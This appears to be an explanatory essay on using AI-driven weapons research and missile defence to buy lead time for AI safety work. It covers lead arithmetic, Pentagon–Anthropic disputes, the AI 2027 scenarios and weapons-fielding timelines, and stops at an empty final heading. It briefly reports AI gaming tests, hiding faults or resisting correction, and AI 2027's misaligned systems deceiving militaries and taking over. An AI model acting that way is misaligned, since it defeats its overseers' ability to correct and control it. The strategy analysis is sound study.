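# Using weapons research and missile defence to gain time before an intelligence explosion, and the risk that AI takes over the weapons

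## What is lead time, and why would an AI developer want more of it?

Strategists who worry about very powerful artificial intelligence (AI) have considered using weapons research to gain time to make it safe. The country or company with the best AI would use moderately advanced systems to design weapons and missile defences. The resulting military strength would hold off its rivals while it worked on the safety of stronger systems. Without that extra time, the leading developer may not finish the safety work before its competitors catch up.

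Such a developer would be preparing for an intelligence explosion, a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI capability once AI systems do most AI research. Until recently, people did nearly all of that research, so their number and working speed limited its pace. Once AI systems can do the same work, developers can run as many copies as their computers allow. These systems design better ones, which do the next round of research faster. Progress accelerates as long as the gain in research speed outweighs the growing difficulty of the remaining problems.

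Writers also speak of recursive self-improvement, which Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes as a spectrum (quoted in Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). At the mild end, AI helps write code for filtering data, as it has for years. At the far end, a model builds its successor, which builds the next, without human intervention or understanding. Amodei thinks AI cannot yet do this but may be able to in the near future.

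Some acceleration has already begun. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated how much Anthropic's models speed up the company's own research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR found capabilities advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025 (uncertainty range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the change. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that if such acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's evaluators found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations (METR, *Independent Assessment of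 AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

A fast rise in capability would be less alarming if developers could rely on their systems to do as intended. A misaligned AI pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Such aims can arise by accident, because training rewards what developers can measure. For example, a model rewarded for code that passes tests may learn to cheat on the tests. People can notice this kind of fault in a weak system and retrain it, but a system more capable than its overseers might hide the fault or resist correction. During an intelligence explosion, it might also be building its successors so quickly that people have little time to inspect them.

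### The leader's dilemma

A lead is the time a rival needs to reach the leader's current AI capability. Lead time is the part of that lead the leader can use for safety work without being overtaken. If a rival advances steadily at the leader's usual pace, a developer with a seven-month lead can halt for seven months before the rival catches up, or develop at half speed for fourteen, since each month at half speed shortens the lead by half a month. A prudent leader would keep some of its lead, because a developer that has used it all must go back to racing, and with more dangerous systems than before.

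This leaves the leader with two bad options. If it slows down for safety, a less careful rival may overtake it, and if it keeps going, it may lose control of its own AI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes a similar dilemma, in which developers who abstain either deny people AI's potential benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian governments, while developers who hurry are being reckless. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, the firms that build the most capable models, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that capabilities might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". The statement also says that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally.

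In a comment on StanislavKrym's forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), the user RogerDearnaley gave illustrative numbers for whether a careful leader should stop alone. In this example, the chance of a good outcome is 80 percent if the careful leader moves quickly, but only 60 percent if any other developer does. Stopping alone would therefore lower the chance of a good outcome, because another developer would move quickly instead.

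The calculation changes if the leader can slow down and still finish first. Suppose extra safety work would raise the leader's chance of a good outcome to 90 percent (an illustrative figure), and let p be the probability that a rival overtakes it while it does that work. Slowing down then gives a chance of 0.9(1 − p) + 0.6p, which exceeds 0.8 only when p is below one third. A longer lead lowers p, which is the main reason a developer that believes itself more careful than its rivals would want one.

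The calculation depends heavily on that belief, and every competitor can hold it about itself. Racing to lengthen a lead also has a drawback. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) accepts that a company in front can pull others more strongly towards better safety practices, but also that being ahead accelerates the whole field.

### How much time safety work might take

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts scenarios by how much political will there is to address misalignment. Plan A is for a world with strong international cooperation, which would allow about ten years of heavy investment in safety and a slow, controlled rise in capability. In Plan B there is less will, but the United States government secures one to three years of lead time for focused safety work. In Plan C, a leading company uses its own lead of two to nine months to work on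 misalignment, then quickly hands over to AI systems in a way that Greenblatt expects might be "janky". In Plan D, the company as a whole gives this work minimal support, and a small internal team does what it can with limited computing power and almost no lead time.

Having more time changes the kind of work researchers can do. In ten years they can try a method, watch it fail and develop another, while two months is enough for little more than applying the methods they already have, perhaps with AI systems doing much of the labour.

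People disagree sharply about how much lead time is enough. Amodei holds that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and calls a stop or pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, though he now wants to slow it down. Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Even with AI speeding up safety research, Lifland does not believe developers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. If Lifland is right, an extra six months would help only a little, but it could decide the outcome if AI-assisted safety work goes quickly. The case for any scheme to gain time therefore depends partly on how fast that work is likely to go.

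### How large the US lead is

The most recent figure comes from Amodei, who says in a passage of 30 November 2026, reproduced by StanislavKrym, that US frontier companies are "rarely more than 6-12 months ahead of Chinese models". This is a ceiling, so the usual lead may be shorter. *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026) gave a consistent estimate in September of around six months, which it attributed to Western experts generally. Amodei also says that US companies are rarely more than a few months apart from one another. A single company that slows down therefore has to worry first about competitors at home, and its own lead time is likely to be shorter than the country's.

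Chinese state media describe a closer race. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap between the two countries' top models at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. This figure is hard to compare with an estimate in months, because converting a percentage gap into time requires knowing how fast scores are rising. On a test that the best models have nearly mastered, even a long lead would show up as only a few points.

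A leader thinking of slowing down may need to know how large the gap would be if it slowed, rather than how large it is today. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) make this argument about the United States and China in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*. They divide Chinese capabilities into a homegrown part, which comes from domestic computing power, talent and data, and a part that derives from the United States. The American part includes smuggled chips, espionage and distillation, a technique in which developers train a model on the answers of a more capable one. A rival that depends heavily on distillation can follow closely and still be slow to overtake, because it has nothing better to copy once the leader stops advancing. A six-month gap could therefore yield much more than six months of lead time, or hardly more, depending on how large the homegrown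 part is.

Recent reporting suggests that American actions can delay Chinese AI models. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites anonymous people familiar with the matter who say that the Chinese company Z.AI did not release its next flagship model in November 2026 as planned, partly because US companies had become better at blocking distillation. Another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses access to computing power abroad, which a US rule that took effect on 19 November aims to restrict. Z.AI has meanwhile released a smaller model that it says matches others three or four times its size. If so, scarcity is also pushing Chinese developers to build more efficient models, and the delays may not last.

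### What a lead of seven months is worth

A lead in months can be converted into a rough difference in capability. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. The tasks are mostly software work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

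Suppose the leader is seven months ahead, near the bottom of Amodei's range, and the rival follows the same curve. Seven months is about 1.9 doublings (7 ÷ 3.6), so the leader's models can handle tasks nearly four times (2^1.9) as long as the rival's. When the leader's best model can complete a task that takes a skilled person 27 hours, the rival's can complete one that takes about seven. A six-month lead gives a ratio of a little over three, and a twelve-month lead gives about ten.

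The doubling time in this calculation is fairly secure. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. A 10 percent error would put the ratio for a seven-month lead between 3.4 and 4.5. The horizons are less certain, and one kind of systematic error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but an error that affects leader and rival equally cancels out of the ratio.

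It is much less clear that a fourfold advantage on test tasks means a fourfold advantage in real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's measure with internal data from OpenAI and Google on the length of task that models complete with 80 percent success. The extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Real projects are messier than tests, and designing a missile is messier than writing most software. The fourfold ratio measures how quickly a lead produces a visible difference between models, but not what the leader could build with that difference.

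The arithmetic also explains why leaders find it so hard to stop. If faster research halved the doubling time to 1.8 months, a seven-month lead would contain nearly four doublings, and the ratio would rise from about four to about fifteen. A lead of the same length is worth far more once an intelligence explosion is under way, so a leader gives up the most by pausing then, which is also when safety work is most urgent.

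### Anthropic's six-week delay

In late November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic, one of the leading companies, had put off training its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). It moved the start of pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It wanted the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision, and called six weeks "very substantial" in so close a race. If Anthropic lost a full six weeks of progress, it would use up about a quarter of a six-month lead.

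The loss is probably much smaller, and so is the effect on the wider danger. Lifland reports that the AI Futures Project's model gives a median delay of two to three days in the arrival of dangerous capabilities, which the forecasters think is slightly too low. Anthropic did not stop its research, so its methods can keep improving while the training run is on hold. The same group estimates that a rule keeping each new model out of capabilities research for its first 14 days would have a larger effect if the company applied it throughout the period of rapid progress, delaying the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks.

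The six weeks may still be useful for that model, since Anthropic's staff can use them to improve its security and alignment before training begins. But two or three days is a very small fraction of the one to three years in Plan B. Even the entire US lead over China, six to twelve months, only just reaches the bottom of that range and is far short of the ten years in Plan A.

An international agreement to slow AI development could provide the missing time. The weapons proposal is meant for a world in which rivals refuse one. At some stage, a developer will have AI that can do much of what skilled engineers do but is not yet superhuman and, the proposal's proponents hope, is still weak enough for people to supervise. The obvious use for such AI is more AI research, and Anthropic's experience suggests that companies already use AI this way to some extent. Under the proposal, the leading developer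 would first put the AI to work on weapons and missile defences. It would let the AI greatly speed up AI research only once military strength had gained more time for safety work.

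## How could weapons gain time, and who could use them?

Military strength could give the leader in AI more time for safety work by slowing its rival down or by making it less dangerous for the leader to go slowly. The leader could slow the rival by pressing it to stop and accept inspection, or by forcibly disabling its computers. It could make going slowly safer by protecting its own data centres from attack, or by building forces that could hold out even if the rival reached superhuman AI first.

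### Protecting the leader's data centres

A leader doing safety work still needs its data centres, because testing and retraining models takes a lot of computing. A rival that expects to fall permanently behind has a reason to destroy those data centres. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024) that countries would have a strong incentive to disable an enemy's computing clusters before they produced weapons nobody else could match.

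Defences would have to be working before such an attack and be able to stop small weapons as well as large ones. *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, describes autonomous drones so small that a few spies could smuggle in large numbers and launch them at a data centre from a few kilometres away. An attacker could also cut off the data centre's electricity or disrupt chip deliveries.

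Defending data centres against missiles keeps the leader's lead from shrinking but doesn't delay the rival. Missile defences also can't stop the rival from stealing the model, and Aschenbrenner warns that a country that copied the weights of an automated AI researcher could start its own intelligence explosion.

### Pressing rivals to stop

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to offer China and other adversaries a deal once it is clear that the United States will win. The United States would promise not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, they would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous technology. He models this on nuclear non-proliferation, in which countries agreed not to build the bomb in exchange for help with peaceful nuclear technology, an arrangement backed by American military power.

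For this to gain time, the rival must believe that it would lose a contest, and the leader must be able to check that the rival has stopped. The rival must also trust the leader to leave it alone afterwards. This may be the hardest condition to meet, because a government that shuts down its AI programme gives up its best chance of resisting the country that demanded the shutdown. In *AI 2027*, the United States and China have both worked on technical means of enforcing an agreement, but at first they fail to reach one because neither wants to be seen giving in or trusts the technology to guarantee the other's honesty.

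Timing is also a problem, because a leader that can make its offer only when it is clearly about to win may by then be deep into the intelligence explosion, when it most needs the extra time. The weapons proposal tries to avoid this by getting military strength from earlier, weaker AI.

### Disabling rivals' computing by force

The leader could gain time without the rival's consent by hacking, sabotaging or bombing the rival's data centres, if it could find and destroy enough of them. In *AI 2027*, the White House asks the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese data centres as a last resort. China is an easy target in that scenario because a single site holds about 60 percent of its AI computing power. A real country that feared such an attack might spread its computers across more sites.

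Even partial damage could gain a lot of time for a leader that is willing to slow down too. Later in the scenario, American cyberattacks and the precautions China must take against them slow Chinese progress by 40 percent. Suppose the leader has a six-month lead and stops completely. A rival working at 60 percent of its normal pace would need ten months to catch up (6 ÷ 0.6). If the leader carried on at half speed, the rival would gain only a tenth of a month every month and need five years (6 ÷ (0.6 − 0.5)), compared with one year at its normal pace (6 ÷ 0.5). The 40 percent figure comes from fiction, and no real rival would stay at a constant speed for five years.

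However, the rival would keep its researchers and methods and could rebuild. Bombing its data centres would also be an act of war against a nuclear-armed country, so the leader would need to be able to deter or withstand retaliation.

### Surviving if the rival gets there first

If the leader slows down and the rival overtakes it, the leader's existing forces might still prevent conquest for a while, because even a superhuman AI needs time to build new weapons. In *AI 2027*, a misaligned superhuman AI puts off an open coup partly because people still have more physical power, including nuclear weapons. But the delay could be short, as Aschenbrenner suggests that superhuman hacking alone might shut down the armed forces of a country without superintelligence. The leader's forces would therefore have to work without vulnerable computer networks, and they would also have to survive weapons that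 nobody has yet designed.

Forces of this kind would not slow the rival, but they could make a careful leader more willing to slow down. In the earlier example, slowing down was worthwhile only if the probability of being overtaken was below one third. If military strength raised the chance of a good outcome after being overtaken from 60 percent to 70, that threshold would rise to one half. It is hard to say whether any weapons could raise the chance that much, since the leader would be using the products of weaker AI against a rival with stronger AI.

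### How a lead of months could become decisive

The most ambitious versions of the strategy aim for a decisive strategic advantage, meaning superiority so great that no rival or coalition can resist. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses the name "dominance doctrine" for the view that the first developer of superintelligence would gain such an advantage. On this view, AI that does AI research widens the leader's technical lead, and the leader then uses its better AI to develop weapons. The leader could then stop every other AI programme by threat or force. A leader that only wanted to protect its data centres would need a much smaller advantage.

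Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so that a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the US-led coalition's lead was in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in military technology, with guided weapons, better sensors and early stealth aircraft. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

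At ten years of progress per year, a lead of two to three years produces a gap of 20 to 30 years, but a lead of six months produces a gap of only about five years, far smaller than the one Iraq faced. Aschenbrenner's further claim that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" therefore needs a separate argument, which is that a few months of a rapid intelligence explosion could separate roughly human-level AI from substantially superhuman AI. The first superhuman systems might then win before anyone had deployed them widely, by hacking an enemy's forces or directing a limited number of drones at its leaders. Aschenbrenner thinks the advantage would hold even against a country with nuclear weapons, which Iraq did not have.

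Aschenbrenner admits that unknown frictions could slow all this down. He also considers a two-year lead healthy but thinks a two-month lead would leave no margin for safety. Amodei's estimate of the US lead over China falls between the two. A more basic difficulty for the weapons proposal is that Aschenbrenner's argument is about superintelligence, while the proposal needs a large military advantage from AI that is not yet superhuman. The comparison with the Gulf War gives little reason to expect such an advantage.

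Amadori and colleagues describe two groups who would reject the dominance doctrine. Some experts expect AI to take over much human work without letting any country prevail over all the others. Others agree that superintelligence would be overwhelmingly powerful but expect people to lose control of it. Supporters of the weapons proposal fall between these groups. They think AI can provide great military power but doubt that anyone yet knows how to control the strongest systems, so they want more time.

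### Military build-up in AI 2027

*AI 2027* has two endings, and both include a race to build weapons. In the story, the leading American company, OpenBrain, finds signs that its best AI system, Agent-4, is misaligned. A Chinese competitor, DeepCent, is only two months behind. A committee of executives and officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4. Those in favour argue that slowing down would lose the American lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project or negotiated a last-minute treaty, both of which seem extreme.

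In the race ending, the committee keeps Agent-4, which designs a successor to serve Agent-4's aims. China, desperate for a slowdown, offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a treaty, but the Americans refuse because they are winning. The successor then persuades the US military that China is building terrible new weapons and promises better ones within months. Chinese AI systems persuade their own government in the same way. By the end of 2028, the new factories are producing a million robots a month. In 2029 the two countries agree to end the build-up, but the agreement is really a bargain between their misaligned AI systems, which kill nearly everyone in 2030.

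In the slowdown ending, the committee votes to reassess, and researchers replace Agent-4 with systems that are easier to understand. OpenBrain loses its lead in the process. It recovers mainly because the president gives it the computers of other American companies, which raises its share of the world's AI computing from 20 to 50 percent. The big military build-up begins only after the researchers have an AI system they consider aligned. Both sides build armed robots and missiles, and in July 2028 their AI systems negotiate a treaty that requires each country to replace its AI chips with ones that can run only an AI built to enforce the treaty.

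Neither ending supports the idea that weapons buy time for safety work. In the race ending, the leading side refuses a pause that its rival is begging for. In the slowdown ending, the time comes from taking over other companies' computers, and weapons mostly add pressure to negotiate. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote a story, so this is evidence only of how some careful forecasters expect governments to behave. They also say that the slowdown ending is not a recommendation. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the same team has since published its own plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China ban runaway intelligence explosions through a deal that each side can verify.

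### Why a government would have to act

An AI company can guard its buildings and networks, but it cannot lawfully field missiles or an army, so the weapons plan needs a government. That government will want a say in how the company uses its lead. In *AI 2027*, the president takes over other companies' computers under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence. The heads of the leading company end up sharing control with five to ten officials.

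This weakens one of the main arguments for the strategy. A careful company may want a longer lead to give it extra months for safety work, but once a government shares control, the company no longer decides alone how to use them. Officials who see the lead mainly as a military asset may prefer to extend it, as they do in the race ending.

It is also unclear how far governments will go. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later review of Aschenbrenner's forecasts, finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. According to the review, the case for a government takeover of the leading AI companies depends on rapid gains in capability, decisive military stakes and AI that remains controllable. The weapons plan depends on much the same conditions, although its supporters hope to act while AI is still weak enough to supervise.

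### What AI developers do for the US military

Several leading developers already work with the Pentagon, though so far they mostly supply general-purpose models. Anthropic, an early partner, signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Its model, Claude, was the first frontier model on the government's classified networks.

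The partnership broke down over Anthropic's ban on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives a timeline based on the later court opinion. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February, Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that the use of Claude in the department's systems was a "significant supply chain risk", a label the government normally reserves for foreign adversaries. Three days later, the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

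Other companies quickly took Anthropic's place. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that by 10 September it had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work to other suppliers (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Users of Maven, the military's intelligence and targeting software, had already switched to models including OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Michael said the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model and now wanted several.

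A military with access to good models may still not use them well. One official, who could not build AI agents on government systems, told Vincent that work that took four hours on those systems could be done in 20 minutes with Claude at home. A military in that position would have to change a lot before it could use AI to develop weapons very quickly.

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, so Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. In August, a federal judge in California found one designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it from doing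 tasks the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar its use in defence work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. A week later, 17 former officials filed a brief in support, including the former national security advisers Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan. According to Vincent's *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision...* (2026), they argued that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for its public positions, and that the ruling would threaten every defence contractor. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse thought a rehearing was likely because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases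 since 2018. The designation upheld in Washington still stood when that article appeared on 20 November.

The dispute suggests that a careful developer would have limited control over a weapons programme. When Anthropic insisted on conditions, the Pentagon replaced it within months, though it did not take over the company or stop its research. A developer that offered to design weapons in return for the government allowing a long pause for safety might also be replaced. But replacing a supplier is easy only while competitors have models that are nearly as good. A company with a much longer lead would have more bargaining power, although the government would also have more reason to take control of it.

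### Could the same weapons let a small group seize power?

People who worry about the concentration of power object that weapons built to hold off a foreign rival could also help a small group take over at home. A leader who wants to rule by force now needs many soldiers and police officers to cooperate, and some may refuse, but robots could remove that check. Aschenbrenner describes armed forces and police that a single political leader controls completely and that always obey, which would end the risk of coups and popular rebellions. He is writing about dictatorships, but the same could happen in any country that replaced most of its soldiers with machines.

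The danger could also come from inside an AI company. In *AI 2027*, some of the executives and officials in charge of the most powerful AI fantasise about taking over the world. A few of them could secretly change the AI's instructions so that it appeared to obey the government while serving them. Fear of one another adds to the temptation, since an executive might want to act before the president could make the AI personally loyal, and the president might have the same worry about the executive.

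One reply is to divide control so that no small group can use the AI alone. The fictional committee requires all its members to approve any change to the AI's instructions, and the committee's formal orders override those of individual leaders. Every member can read the records of everyone's conversations with the AI, so nobody can secretly use it to plot against the others. The researchers can also read the AI's reasoning, which makes a hidden loyalty easier to detect. Aschenbrenner replies instead that democracies cannot avoid the danger by holding back, because an authoritarian government that gained these forces first could use them at home and abroad with even fewer limits.

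Divided control would make it harder for one faction to seize power but would do less to restrain the committee as a whole. In *AI 2027*, the committee includes the president and several allies but few supporters of the opposition, whose candidate wants Congress to control the AI. The vice president replies that Congress would be too slow. A weapons race would make that reply more persuasive, and secrecy would leave fewer outsiders able to object. Rodriguez and Cox describe the story's outcomes as either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, so even the ending in which people keep control of the AI is hardly reassuring.

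Anthropic refused to allow two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, that are also among the most useful to anyone planning to seize power. Restrictions in a supplier's contract are one possible safeguard. The Pentagon maintains that the law should set the limits, and there is a good democratic argument against letting a private company decide what an elected government may do. But a group seizing power might also control how officials interpret the law.

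The risk also depends on the type of weapon. Interceptors that shoot down long-range missiles are of little use for controlling a population, but armed drones and robots could be used on any street. A government that relied mainly on missile defence and kept human crews in its other forces would create less danger at home, though it might have to give up some of the speed and numbers that make autonomous weapons attractive.

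## How quickly could AI turn weapons research into working weapons?

A new weapon cannot hold off a rival until enough working copies are in service. The time from the start of research to that point is the fielding time, and in the United States it is usually very long. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reports in its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) that the Pentagon's major programmes now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability. GAO expects the average to rise, because several programmes have postponed intermediate steps without changing their delivery dates. The Pentagon also has a faster route, meant to take five years, but 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025 started with immature technology.

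For the weapons proposal to work, AI would have to make this process several times faster.

### Which steps AI can shorten

Engineers design a weapon and test it, often revising the design when a test fails. Factories then produce it in quantity, and the armed forces deploy it and learn to fight with it. AI helps most with design, because much of that work already happens on computers.

Engineers at the US nuclear weapons laboratories used AI and 3D printing to design, build and flight-test a vehicle called Aires Tide in five months, compared with about two years by conventional methods, according to Aerospace Testing International. The vehicle measures the heat and vibration a nuclear weapon would meet on the way to its target. An official quoted in Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests* said the laboratories were producing the vehicles in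 weeks, at a fifteenth of the usual cost. But Aires Tide is a technology demonstrator that nobody plans to mass-produce. The head of the agency behind it hopes to field new nuclear weapons much faster by similar methods, yet still describes warhead development as "measured in years" (Williams (2026), in *This Is Not Your Father’s Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*).

AI can also stand in for engineers that a weapons programme does not have. *Using AI for Weapons Development* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an Anthropic report on a group in northern Yemen that used Claude instead of human software engineers in three rocket and missile programmes. The group ran several copies of Claude at once and gave each a role, such as writing code or reviewing it. This saved labour on guidance software, which is only one part of a missile. The stated goal for one of the missiles was a range of more than 2,000 km.

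Testing is harder to speed up. Simulations can reveal some faults before anyone builds a prototype, but engineers still have to fly a new missile, and if it crashes they need another one. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, an analysis of whether AI could help one country destroy another's nuclear forces, Pimpale points out that even infinitely capable AI would have to wait for people to run experiments. The delay should be shortest for weapons that are cheap and easy to test. Pimpale is more confident about solid-state lasers than about other beam weapons, partly because engineers can do most of the testing in ordinary air instead of in space.

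Production and deployment depend on factories, materials and manual labour. Pimpale estimates that a silo for one of today's long-range US interceptors costs about $21 million, and doubts that AI would make silos much quicker to build. Interceptors in orbit would need rockets instead of silos. Pimpale considers a fleet of 100,000, each weighing about a tonne. If one rocket could carry 100 tonnes, launching them all would take 1,000 launches, or more than one a day for two years.

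Simple weapons can be developed much faster. In July 2026 the Pentagon asked for long-range weapons that cost less than $250,000 each and would be ready to demonstrate within three months (Peck 2026, *Pentagon calls for cheaper long-range strike weapons*). A company could probably meet that deadline only if it already had most of a design, and it would then still have to produce the weapon in large numbers.

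### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, gives the benefit of speeding up only part of a job. Let p be the share of the original time that goes on work AI can speed up, and let s be how many times faster AI does that work. The whole job then becomes S times faster, where

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose thinking takes up 60 percent of a ten-year weapons programme, and AI does it ten times faster. The six years of thinking shrink to 0.6 years, but the four years of tests, construction and other physical work do not change. The programme therefore takes 4.6 years, and the overall speedup, S, is about 2.2. If AI did the thinking instantly, the programme would still take four years.

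The share of time spent on thinking matters more here than the speed of the AI. If thinking took up 90 percent of a ten-year programme, the same tenfold improvement would cut the programme to 1.9 years. Even if AI worked instantly, the programme could be finished in seven months only if thinking took up more than 94 percent of the original time.

Aires Tide went from about 24 months to five, which makes S about 4.8. That is much higher than in the first example, but 3D printing also sped up some of the physical work, and a single test vehicle needs far less physical work than an arsenal.

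Amdahl's law slightly underestimates how much a determined government could speed up weapons development, because it treats the physical work as fixed. Better simulations might reduce the number of test flights. A government could also build factories before the design was final and accept that it might have to rebuild some of them.

### Pimpale's estimate of two to five years

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and manufacture by the mid-2030s, even without progress in robotics. Pimpale bases this partly on the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace.

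| Type of spending | Share of total | What it mainly pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 28–48% | Engineers' pay and analysis, with some test facilities, propellant and hardware |
| Sales and administration | 21–22% | Finance, legal work, contracts, compliance and business development |
| Cost of revenues | 31–51% | Technicians, manufacturing and quality engineers, materials and purchased parts |

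Most of the spending in the first two rows pays for thinking work. If AI made all of it free, the companies would still have to pay the costs in the third row, so their total costs would fall by a factor of two to three. A tenfold reduction would also require cutting the third-row costs by roughly 70 to 80 percent.

Pimpale gives some reasons to think a tenfold cost reduction is possible. Star trackers, which satellites use to work out which way they are pointing, can cost over $100,000, although their physical parts may cost only a few thousand. Much of the rest covers research and testing, whose cost is spread over very few units. Military products also involve more paperwork and need staff with security clearances, who are scarce and expensive, whereas an AI system would need clearance only once. These savings seem plausible for specialised parts, but the accounts alone support a much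 smaller reduction.

Lower costs also do not necessarily speed up development. A company that replaced a hundred engineers with AI would save a lot of money but might still wait months for a test range. Cheaper weapons would mainly let a government build more of them at once.

Pimpale estimates that a country with a sufficient AI lead could become capable of a disarming first strike in two to five years. Such an attack is meant to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they can be used. The country would need satellites and underwater drones to track submarines, more accurate missiles and a large missile defence. The United States has a programme for radar satellites that might help find submarines, but it does not plan to launch the first until 2028.

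Pimpale admits that it is an open question whether AI can greatly speed up the design and production of hardware on this scale. The scenario is set in the mid-2030s and assumes AI that can do nearly all routine office work and most programming. AI may reach that level sooner, but then the two to five years would only start earlier. Finishing in two years would be remarkably fast for a government whose major programmes usually take 12.

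### Could AI compress a century of military science into a decade?

Scientific breakthroughs might produce weapons that nobody is planning for yet. *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), illustrates this with submarines, which can deter an attack because they are hard to find. If AI made undersea sensing advance ten times faster by 2030, then by 2040 the field would have made a century of progress at the old rate. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry its nuclear missiles. Before the last of them first deployed, the science of finding submarines would be 50 years beyond where it was once expected to be when that submarine retired.

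The tenfold rate is an assumption. Pruet and colleagues note that researchers have very few measurements of how much AI speeds up science and no sound way to project them forward. They contrast Microsoft's goal of fitting 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials into 25 with a warning that AI could slow science down by making flawed theories useful enough that researchers keep them for longer. Even if the optimists are right, it would take much more work to turn a method that finds submarines in an experiment into a network of sensors covering an ocean.

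*Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, a Los Alamos National Laboratory paper (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), gives the best reason to expect some very fast breakthroughs. It argues that AI can try huge numbers of ideas when each is cheap to check. A team of mathematicians looking for a way to break codes might spend about $1 million on each long-shot idea. AI can generate and test a thousand new algorithms for a few hundred dollars in a few minutes, so the search can be worthwhile even if each attempt is very unlikely to succeed. This works well for software and mathematics, where a computer can do the checking, but less well for missiles, because engineers cannot fully check a design without flying it.

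Generous and colleagues also describe defence planning as relying on two clocks, one for science and one for weapons programmes, and expect AI to put them out of sync. Construction of the first Columbia-class submarine formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. Even modest changes to existing warheads typically take a decade. Generous and colleagues worry mainly that American forces could not adapt quickly enough if an enemy exploited new science. The same delays would hold back a leader that made the discoveries first, because it would still have to build and deploy the weapons.

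### Why armed forces adopt new weapons slowly

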